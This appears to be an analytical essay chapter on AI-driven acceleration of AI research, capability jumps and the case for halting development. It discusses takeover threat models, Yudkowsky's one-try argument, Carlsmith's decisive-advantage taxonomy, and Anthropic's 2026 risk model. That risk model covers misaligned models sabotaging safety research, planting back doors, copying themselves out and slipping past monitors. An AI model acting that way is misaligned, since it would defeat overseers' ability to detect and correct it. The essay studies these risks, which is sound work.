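Thorstad wrote before AI had done much AI research. By 2026 companies could measure its contribution directly, and Anthropic's figures from June are among the most detailed. Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times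 as much, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of this kind at the company and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Tests with a fixed task are easier to interpret. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not imply that real training would become 52 times faster.

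A task with less room for improvement shows how much that matters. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they have already found many of the improvements. In July METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs costing more than $10,000, it put the agents' "expenditure horizon", a measure that compares their progress with what human effort buys, at no more than $3,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people. Large gains when agents first work on a task are therefore a poor guide to their later gains.

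Choosing what to work on has been harder to automate than doing the work. Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the session up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, where the human's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence that their judgement is getting better, but the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because it comes only from moments when the researcher had done badly.

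In one project, Claude agents did everything except choose the problem and write the scoring rules. The task was to train a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor and recover as much as possible of the performance lost by not training on correct answers. Two researchers recovered 23% of that loss in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, their method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

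OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also found uneven progress. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. But Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. By Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents fail at limit how much their successes can speed up research overall.

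### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

The most thorough study of the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

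METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and 80% of a 90% increase is roughly the 70% that Häggström cited. METR's guess is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the pace of AI progress doubled, AI would have to be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of the old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, and Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments does not increase, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine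 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold. The similar figures give her estimate some support, but self-reports are weak evidence, and her calculation depends on rough assumptions at every step.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. His remark may reflect a change since October, but the October report deserves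 more weight because it rested on measurements, whereas he was speaking in an interview. The report shows, at least, that a company can have AI write most of its code without progressing noticeably faster.

METR also analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In November it calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The calculation does not show how much of the speed-up came from AI systems doing research and how much from human ideas, data or computing power.

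Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reacted strongly to the evidence of acceleration. In their November update, they all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Because they relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, their forecast adds little independent support to measurements of acceleration.

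These results are good evidence that a, the weight of AI labour in research, is rising fast at some companies. They are much weaker evidence about r. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would cut the doubling time from six months to one or two, a three- to sixfold acceleration that would happen even with r below 1. A process that later slows down could easily produce a doubled pace. Computing power was also growing throughout the period, and people were still choosing the problems.

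*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is the one finding that bears more directly on r. If r were very low, faster research would soon exhaust the easy improvements and the acceleration would fade. A year without strong signs of this makes the lowest values of r less plausible, but it cannot distinguish 0.8 from 1.2, because that difference takes many doublings to show. No company has published the data needed to tell them apart, which would show whether successive doublings get shorter while AI's share of the work and the supply of chips stay the same.

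### A sharp level on a smooth spectrum

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026, quoted in Häggström), Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "a broad spectrum of activities" and objects that people treat it as all or nothing. At one end are things that AI companies have done for years, such as using models to write code that filters data or to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips. At the other end is full RSI, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous and may soon be possible. He wants a principled way to draw a line somewhere short of full RSI.

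He is right that RSI comes in degrees, but a smooth spectrum can still contain a sharp critical level, as it did when Fermi's reactor gradually approached k = 1. Similarly, AI's share of research could rise by a few percentage points a month, and a × r could pass 1 without anyone at the company noticing at the time.

The critical level need not be at the far end of the spectrum. If r is 1.5 and AI labour can replace human labour smoothly, progress starts to accelerate by itself while people are still doing much of the research. If some essential task stays at human speed, the critical level is at full automation. If r is below 1, companies could reach full RSI without passing any critical level of this kind. Any danger would then come from how fast AI improved before progress fizzled out, or from what people no longer understood. People could lose that understanding gradually, with no critical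 level.

Nobody can tell from present evidence which of these cases is real. In the first case, a rule that prohibited only full RSI would come too late to prevent a runaway process. That possibility is a reason to set the limit earlier, as Amodei proposes to do with waiting periods before new models can work on their successors.

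## Whether AI abilities arrive in jumps, and whether the case for a halt needs them to

A small step in AI development could have a large effect through self-improvement. Passing a missing-piece threshold could also abruptly give a model a dangerous ability, without any feedback. How likely this is depends partly on how often progress jumps, which we can estimate roughly from other technologies.

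### Jumps in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues searched history for discontinuities, jumps well beyond what a trend's earlier course would predict. They collected about ninety suggestions, many in answer to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They then looked for data and ended up with 38 trends, including building heights, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the ratings of chess programs.

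The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has made a hundred years' progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least ten years, and classed a jump as large if it was at least a hundred years. It called a jump robust if, in its judgement, the jump clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

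The search found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of these 14 jumps. Because the group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

The size of a jump also depends on how we extend the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it followed a steeper curve, which fits the data better.

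Some of the ten events did involve thresholds. The clearest example in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows a different mechanism. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it could not fly the 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept getting faster as their range grew, and by the time they could cross the ocean, they did it at four times the speed of a liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped, even though aeroplanes had improved gradually. Similarly, an AI could slowly get better at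 every part of a cyberattack but become useful to attackers only when it could complete the last part.

A jump of this kind can be predictable. An unpowered missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane in the 1950s. Grace points out that anyone who watched the speed of rockets rise could have predicted that the record for crossing the Atlantic would jump once rockets could make the trip. Evidence of jumps therefore supports the blindness premise only if nobody can track the quantities behind them.

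Trends in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, also had far more jumps (4.6 on average) than trends in all other measures (0.7). If AI is similar, particular skills will jump more often than overall usefulness. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in image recognition up to 2012, contained a jump of ten years. But these are only two trends, and the second covered only about two years.

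### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Language models provide more direct evidence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They listed dozens of such abilities. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they needed 175 billion for sums with four or five digits.

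One of their examples shows that a model's failure at a task doesn't prove that larger models will fail too. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. But PaLM, a later model of the same basic design, beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. A typical test gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. The table shows this for a task of 20 steps.

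| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Longest task with at least a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 steps |
| 85% | 4% | 4 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99%, success on the whole task rises from about 1% to 82%. Someone who saw only the success rate for the whole task might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

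Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give full credit or none.

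This explains many jumps well, but the jumps are still real. A person who needs all twenty steps done may get nothing from nineteen, and a cyberattack that needs every step to work would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding as accuracy per step rises. The explanation does weaken the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, since a developer who tracks accuracy per step can estimate when whole tasks will start to succeed.

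The estimate can still go wrong, because accuracy per step is not constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because seeing their own mistakes made further ones more likely. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reason before they answer largely avoided it. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps in one go, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. A forecaster who extrapolated from models without reasoning would have badly underestimated GPT-5.

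Some researchers also dispute that better scoring removes the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) concludes, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear when a model's pretraining loss reaches "a certain tipping point", and that continuous metrics do not eliminate this point. The 2024 paper also criticises the Brier score, one of the smoother measures that Schaeffer and colleagues used. This score penalises the squared error of a model's probabilities. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of the first option gets an average penalty of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, although neither uses any information about the questions. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore partly reflect something other than the ability being tested. A survey, *Emergent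 Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that the mirage explanation falters on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders).

Chance also affects whether an ability appears to arrive in a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared many models of the same size that differed only in their random starting conditions. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one good at an addition task and one bad at it. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on which group each model falls into.

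In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside models when they gain an ability. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each size from ten random starting points. In a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply. The timing varied between runs, but the rise came earlier on average in larger models. The probability itself jumped, so the jump was not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

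The jump happened because the model had learned which earlier parts of the text to draw on. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability early. This is an example of a missing-piece threshold, and the model's size alone was not enough to predict when a given training run would pass it.

These were tiny models and narrow skills, however. Taking over a computer network requires many skills, and if a model acquires them at different times, many small jumps add up to a fairly smooth rise in the overall ability. A broad ability would jump only if many skills arrived together, or if one missing skill had been holding back all the others.

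### Task lengths and capability scores

Broad measures of AI ability have risen fairly smoothly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of software tasks that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to METR (2026), this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months from 2023 onwards on a revised set of tasks. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

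Rapid growth of this kind does not require a sudden change in the models. In the pⁿ formula, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. For example, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% takes the longest task the model has at least an even chance of completing from 68 steps to 138. If the error rate kept halving at a steady pace, the gains would look unimpressive on a test of short tasks, but the length of task the model can complete would grow exponentially.

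The METR series provides little evidence about late 2026. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in August the newest model on its list was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May.

A better source for recent months is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason before answering. Models without such training improved by only 6 points a year. The faster rise began with a small jump, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, against 130 for the best model three months before. At 6 points a year, reaching that score would have taken nearly a year longer.

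The scores of late 2026 were above the newer trend too. A line that starts from o1-mini and rises 14 points a year reaches about 167 in early November. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, and a week later found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Both models were about six months ahead of that line. Individual scores can be off by around three points either way, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. The lead also looks more like faster progress than a single leap, since GPT-6 Astra had already reached 169.

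Six months is tiny by AI Impacts' standard, but that standard suits slow technologies. The best score rose by 26 points in the 21 months between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. If one model had made that entire gain overnight, it would have counted as a discontinuity of less than two years, far short of the ten years the study required. AI could therefore jump by enough to overwhelm its developers' precautions without meeting AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity.

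An index of AI abilities averages over many skills, so it can rise smoothly while one of them jumps. A smooth rise is good evidence against frequent leaps in general ability, but much weaker evidence against a leap in a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking.

### From chimpanzees to humans

The best-known argument that intelligence has a threshold comes from evolution. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, with no extra module for engineering, but it is three or four times larger. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* notes that our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps. Yet people have gone to the moon, which is far beyond anything chimpanzees can do. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that AI, too, could probably pass a point at which a small further improvement of the same kind makes a vast practical difference.

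This is a single case, though, and there are several reasons to doubt that AI will repeat it.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit one of them, which is that AIs had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the beginning. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from knowledge people have passed on. A human who grew up alone without language could not build a rocket, and people with brains like ours lived for many thousands of years before anyone did. If the decisive step was gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge, AI may have no equivalent step ahead, because developers train it on what people have already accumulated.

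Evolution also didn't select our ancestors for their ability to do science, so a large potential gain in that ability could go unused for a long time. AI companies constantly test their models for useful abilities and compete to improve them, so they are less likely to miss a large, cheap gain. But the rapid progress after the first reasoning models shows that they sometimes do.

Brain size is also a poor guide to how far away a threshold might be. According to the supplement itself, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is five or six successive increases by a factor of three or four. The models improved greatly, but no single increase produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. This does not refute the argument, because parameters are not brain cells.

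Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Clara Collier points out in *More Was Possible* (2025), her *Asterisk* review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that AI has spent plenty of time there. This counts against a very sharp threshold within the human range, but not against one above it.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

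Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their case for a halt depends on AI abilities arriving in jumps. In their view, thresholds affect how soon people must act, not the outcome. They compare waiting for AI to surpass people at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when the hominids are halfway to the moon.

Collier disagrees. The book says humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. She argues that this makes failure nearly certain only if today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing about it. If progress is continuous, even if fast, people can learn from the mistakes of each generation and have "more than one shot at the goal". She therefore finds the book's certainty hard to believe "without some radical discontinuity", and complains that its authors barely defend that idea.

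Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, answered her on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, can't improve itself much until people have already lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He also objected that continuous progress can be fast. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* extrapolates existing trends and still ends in an intelligence explosion. He agreed that learning from weaker AIs would help, but he thought it would give people practice at an easier problem without giving them an extra try at the hard one.

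In the discussion that followed, Clara Collier accepted that she had gone too far in saying that the book requires an intelligence explosion. She maintained that its story still requires a sharp break between Sable and earlier systems, since Sable becomes able to escape its developers overnight. Another participant replied that Sable differs from its predecessors only in degree. He argued that a step of that size would not be strange, because real training runs already combine several major technical advances.

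Both have a point. The fictional AI does cross an important threshold in one night, but the 20-step task shows that an AI can cross a threshold in what it can accomplish without a jump in its underlying abilities.

It is harder to tell whether safety methods that work below such a line still work above it. Collier notes that overtly hostile behaviour, like that of Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney, became very rare as developers improved their techniques. Her opponents cite fixes that did not carry over, such as training that made models refuse dangerous requests in English but not in Portuguese. If safeguards can break suddenly while capability rises steadily, smooth trends in benchmark scores offer little reassurance. But a few broken safeguards don't establish the claim in the book's title, that all future ones will fail.

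By the end, Collier and Harms disagreed less about the danger than the review suggested. Collier said she would accept a book arguing that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. Harms granted that the book does not prove this outcome is certain. A case for a halt needs only the weaker claim, provided that the chance is high enough and a halt would reduce it. Her criticism therefore weakens the book's claim of certainty more than it weakens the policy the book proposes.

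Whether abilities arrive in jumps does affect the timing of a halt. If dangerous abilities grow gradually and developers can learn as they go, stopping later may remain possible, and the benefits of continuing for a while count for more. The case for stopping at once, because the next model might be the fatal one, requires either a jump or a critical level that nobody can see.

Collier's other argument is a problem for the existence premise. She doubts that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because a takeover would also depend on factors such as slow laboratory experiments and how people respond. If she is right, the critical level depends partly on conditions outside the AI. Better defences could raise it, much as cadmium strips raised the size at which Fermi's pile became self-sustaining, and careless deployment could lower it. A developer could therefore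 measure a model's abilities perfectly and still not know how close it was to the critical level.

### Danger without a critical level of capability

One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a gradual loss of control could be worse than Collier supposed, because the point of no return might come long before AI visibly took over. He gave the stock market as an example. He thought little of its value had depended on AI five years earlier. No single model changed that, but by 2025 so much of the market's value depended on AI that others in the discussion were warning that a ban on further development would likely cause a crash.

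Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including David Krueger, whose newsletter published *Stop AI Now*, give a full account of this kind of danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power even when they have no vote. As AI becomes a cheaper replacement for people, institutions have less reason to look after them. The losses can also reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

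People could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize power and every system did what its owner wanted. This would not require a jump in AI abilities. If, for illustration, people lost 3% of their remaining influence every year, they would have about half of their original influence after 23 years and about a fifth after 53, and no single year would stand out as the one in which they lost control.

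The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems and the erosion of trust and political institutions. Society might survive each harm alone, but together they could weaken it until a shock it would once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

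Neither account includes measurements of how fast such a decline would be, and both have to assume that people would not correct course in time. A slow decline would give them many chances to do so, especially early on, for example by taxing the owners of AI or reserving certain decisions for humans. The reply is that the people with the most reason to act would be losing the power to do so.

If these dangers are real, a halt tied to one level of capability would be a poor defence against them. A rule that stopped development just short of full RSI would not take effect while AI well below that level replaced workers and officials. A halt to development also would not stop people from using existing models, and companies could go on finding new uses for them for years.

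An early halt would still help somewhat, because weaker AI can replace fewer people. But if there is no critical level that development must not pass, people have to weigh the risk of each step against its benefits. They could also reduce the risk by restricting how companies and governments use AI, an option that a threshold argument gives them little reason to consider.

Kasirzadeh's account does include a kind of critical level, the point at which a weakened society can no longer survive a shock. This is a threshold in the condition of society rather than in the ability of any model, so a society could pass it during a complete halt in AI development if the systems already in use kept weakening it.

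## Whether passing the level would be catastrophic and irreversible

An AI that became able to take over the world would do no harm merely by having the ability. Four more things would have to go wrong before the result was an irreversible catastrophe:

1. Aims: the AI is misaligned, or a malicious person directs it.
2. Access: it can act on the world, for instance through the internet, money or people who follow its instructions.
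3. Defences: the people and systems that should stop it fail.
4. No recovery: nobody can undo the damage.

The severity premise claims that all of this is likely once AI passes the critical level. The chance is a product, in which each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(catastrophe) = P(aims) × P(access, given aims) × P(defences fail, given aims and access) × P(no recovery, given all three)

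Each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. Suppose someone instead considers each step by itself and puts harmful aims at 30%, access at 50%, failed defences at 30% and no recovery at 40%. If the steps are independent, these numbers multiply to 1.8%. But an AI clever enough to hide harmful aims from its developers would probably also be good at gaining access, getting past defences and resisting correction. The second column of the table allows for this.

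| Step | If the steps are independent | If earlier steps make later ones likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aims | 30% | 30% |
| Access | 50% | 80% |
| Defences fail | 30% | 70% |
| No recovery | 40% | 80% |
| All four | 1.8% | 13% |

Two people could agree on how likely each step is by itself and still differ sevenfold about the danger, because both columns are consistent with the same overall probability for each step. For example, access can be 80% likely for an AI with harmful aims and still 50% likely overall, if it is about 37% likely for other AIs.

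Dependence can also make a catastrophe less likely. If developers usually noticed harmful aims and withheld access, lowering the chance of access to 10%, the total in the first column would drop to about 0.4%.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a chain of this kind in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that near misses lead people to shut down the AI, and 20% that the AI could not defeat humanity anyway. The chance that none of these happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

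Max Harms replied that this argument commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, so better methods are less likely to work. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% would double the final estimate to 5.2%. The chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as misuse, which the blogger put at 8%. Harms added that long chains can make the risk look too high. For example, a seemingly optimistic 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of doom.

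Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection. He said he had made each estimate assuming the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also go wrong by forgetting to multiply at all. The method is legitimate, but his result depends heavily on how far he adjusted each number. He also considered 2.6% appallingly high and wanted the world to do much more about it, so a low estimate doesn't necessarily lead to complacency.

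### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky's best-known argument is about the last step, that there would be no recovery. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) restates it for artificial superintelligence (ASI). At some point there will be enough machine intelligence to kill everyone if it turns against people. Before then, developers can test their safety methods only on AIs too weak to do this. An AI that reasons well can tell which situation it is in, so its good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of what it would do once it was strong. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The methods therefore have to work the first time in conditions that nobody could safely test, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again.

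He draws some of his examples from space flight. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander so that they could correct faults from Earth by sending software updates. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, and they never regained contact. The fault had destroyed the means of correcting faults, as if a mistake at Fermi's pile had melted the cadmium rods. An AI that resisted correction would also prevent engineers from fixing its faults, but it would do so deliberately.

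NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that propellant vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that tests on Earth had not reproduced. Yudkowsky points out that NASA understood the physics of the probe far better than anyone understands what happens inside an AI.

Yudkowsky claims only that developers will not learn enough from weaker AIs, not that they can learn nothing. He also wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

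A failure is permanent if there is only one try, but that doesn't make it likely. In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one reader noted that both sides in a war get only one try and that one of them often succeeds. Germany's single attempt to get around France's Maginot Line, another of Yudkowsky's examples, was very successful. Another reader thought the real disagreement was about how much of what people learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones, and that historical analogies could not settle it. That seems right. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to expect some lessons not to carry over, but we can't tell how many from the space probes.

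### Which parts of the argument hold

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) separates the claim that there is only one try from the claims that usually accompany it. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water has only one try at not being fatally poisoned by it, but they don't worry because the water is very unlikely to contain poison. Any risk of extinction also allows only one try, so having only one try is alarming only if there is some reason to think failure is reasonably likely.

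People sometimes succeed at a hard task on the first try by practising in similar conditions where less is at stake, as they did before the moon landing. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that such practice won't teach developers enough. That claim needs its own evidence, separate from the evidence that passing the level would be catastrophic and irreversible.

Carlsmith then asks when a critical try would occur. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. If an AI has this advantage, people's survival depends on what it chooses to do, so developers must have got its motives right by then. Carlsmith accepts this part of the argument but doubts that any single AI has to reach that position. He distinguishes four ways AIs could hold the advantage.

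| Kind of advantage | What it means | Prospects for avoiding it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough |
| Coordination | Several AIs could take over together and are able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to defend them against others |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose control if many AIs sought power within a short time, even separately | Harder still, because keeping AIs from coordinating would not be enough |
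| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long time | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

Several AIs might seek power at once without coordinating. For instance, a war could weaken everyone's defences and give many AIs the same opportunity.

This analysis changes the severity premise in two ways. First, reaching a decisive advantage removes one protection against catastrophe, the AI's inability to take over, and leaves people relying on its aims. If those aims are good, people could pass this critical level unharmed, as Fermi's group passed k = 1. Anyone who holds the severity premise must therefore also show that alignment is likely to fail. Second, the analysis supports Collier's point that the critical level depends partly on conditions outside the AI. Carlsmith recommends working to ensure that no single AI can ever take over.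 If that succeeded, AI could become superhuman without any one system reaching a unilateral advantage. He is much less hopeful about groups of AIs, and thinks that if development continues unabated, some set of them will probably become able to take over by coordinating.

### Why evaluators rated the risk as low in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies a chain of probabilities to real models, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. The company considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors for later models to use and copying itself to outside computers. It then estimates how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it could do and whether the company would prevent it. Its most important claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities,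 meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight on purpose. Much of the rest follows from that claim, because if models cannot hide their misconduct, monitors' failure to find any of the worst kind is good evidence that it isn't happening.

Anthropic also expects a misaligned model to attempt harm more than once. If monitors had an independent 20% chance of noticing each attempt, they would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one of ten. The company could then correct the problem. However, this reasoning works best for harm that builds up over many attempts. A model that copied itself to outside computers might need to succeed only once, and monitors would have a 20% chance of catching it. The chances may not be independent either, since a model that had found a blind spot could use it every time.

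Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their alignment training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

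This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

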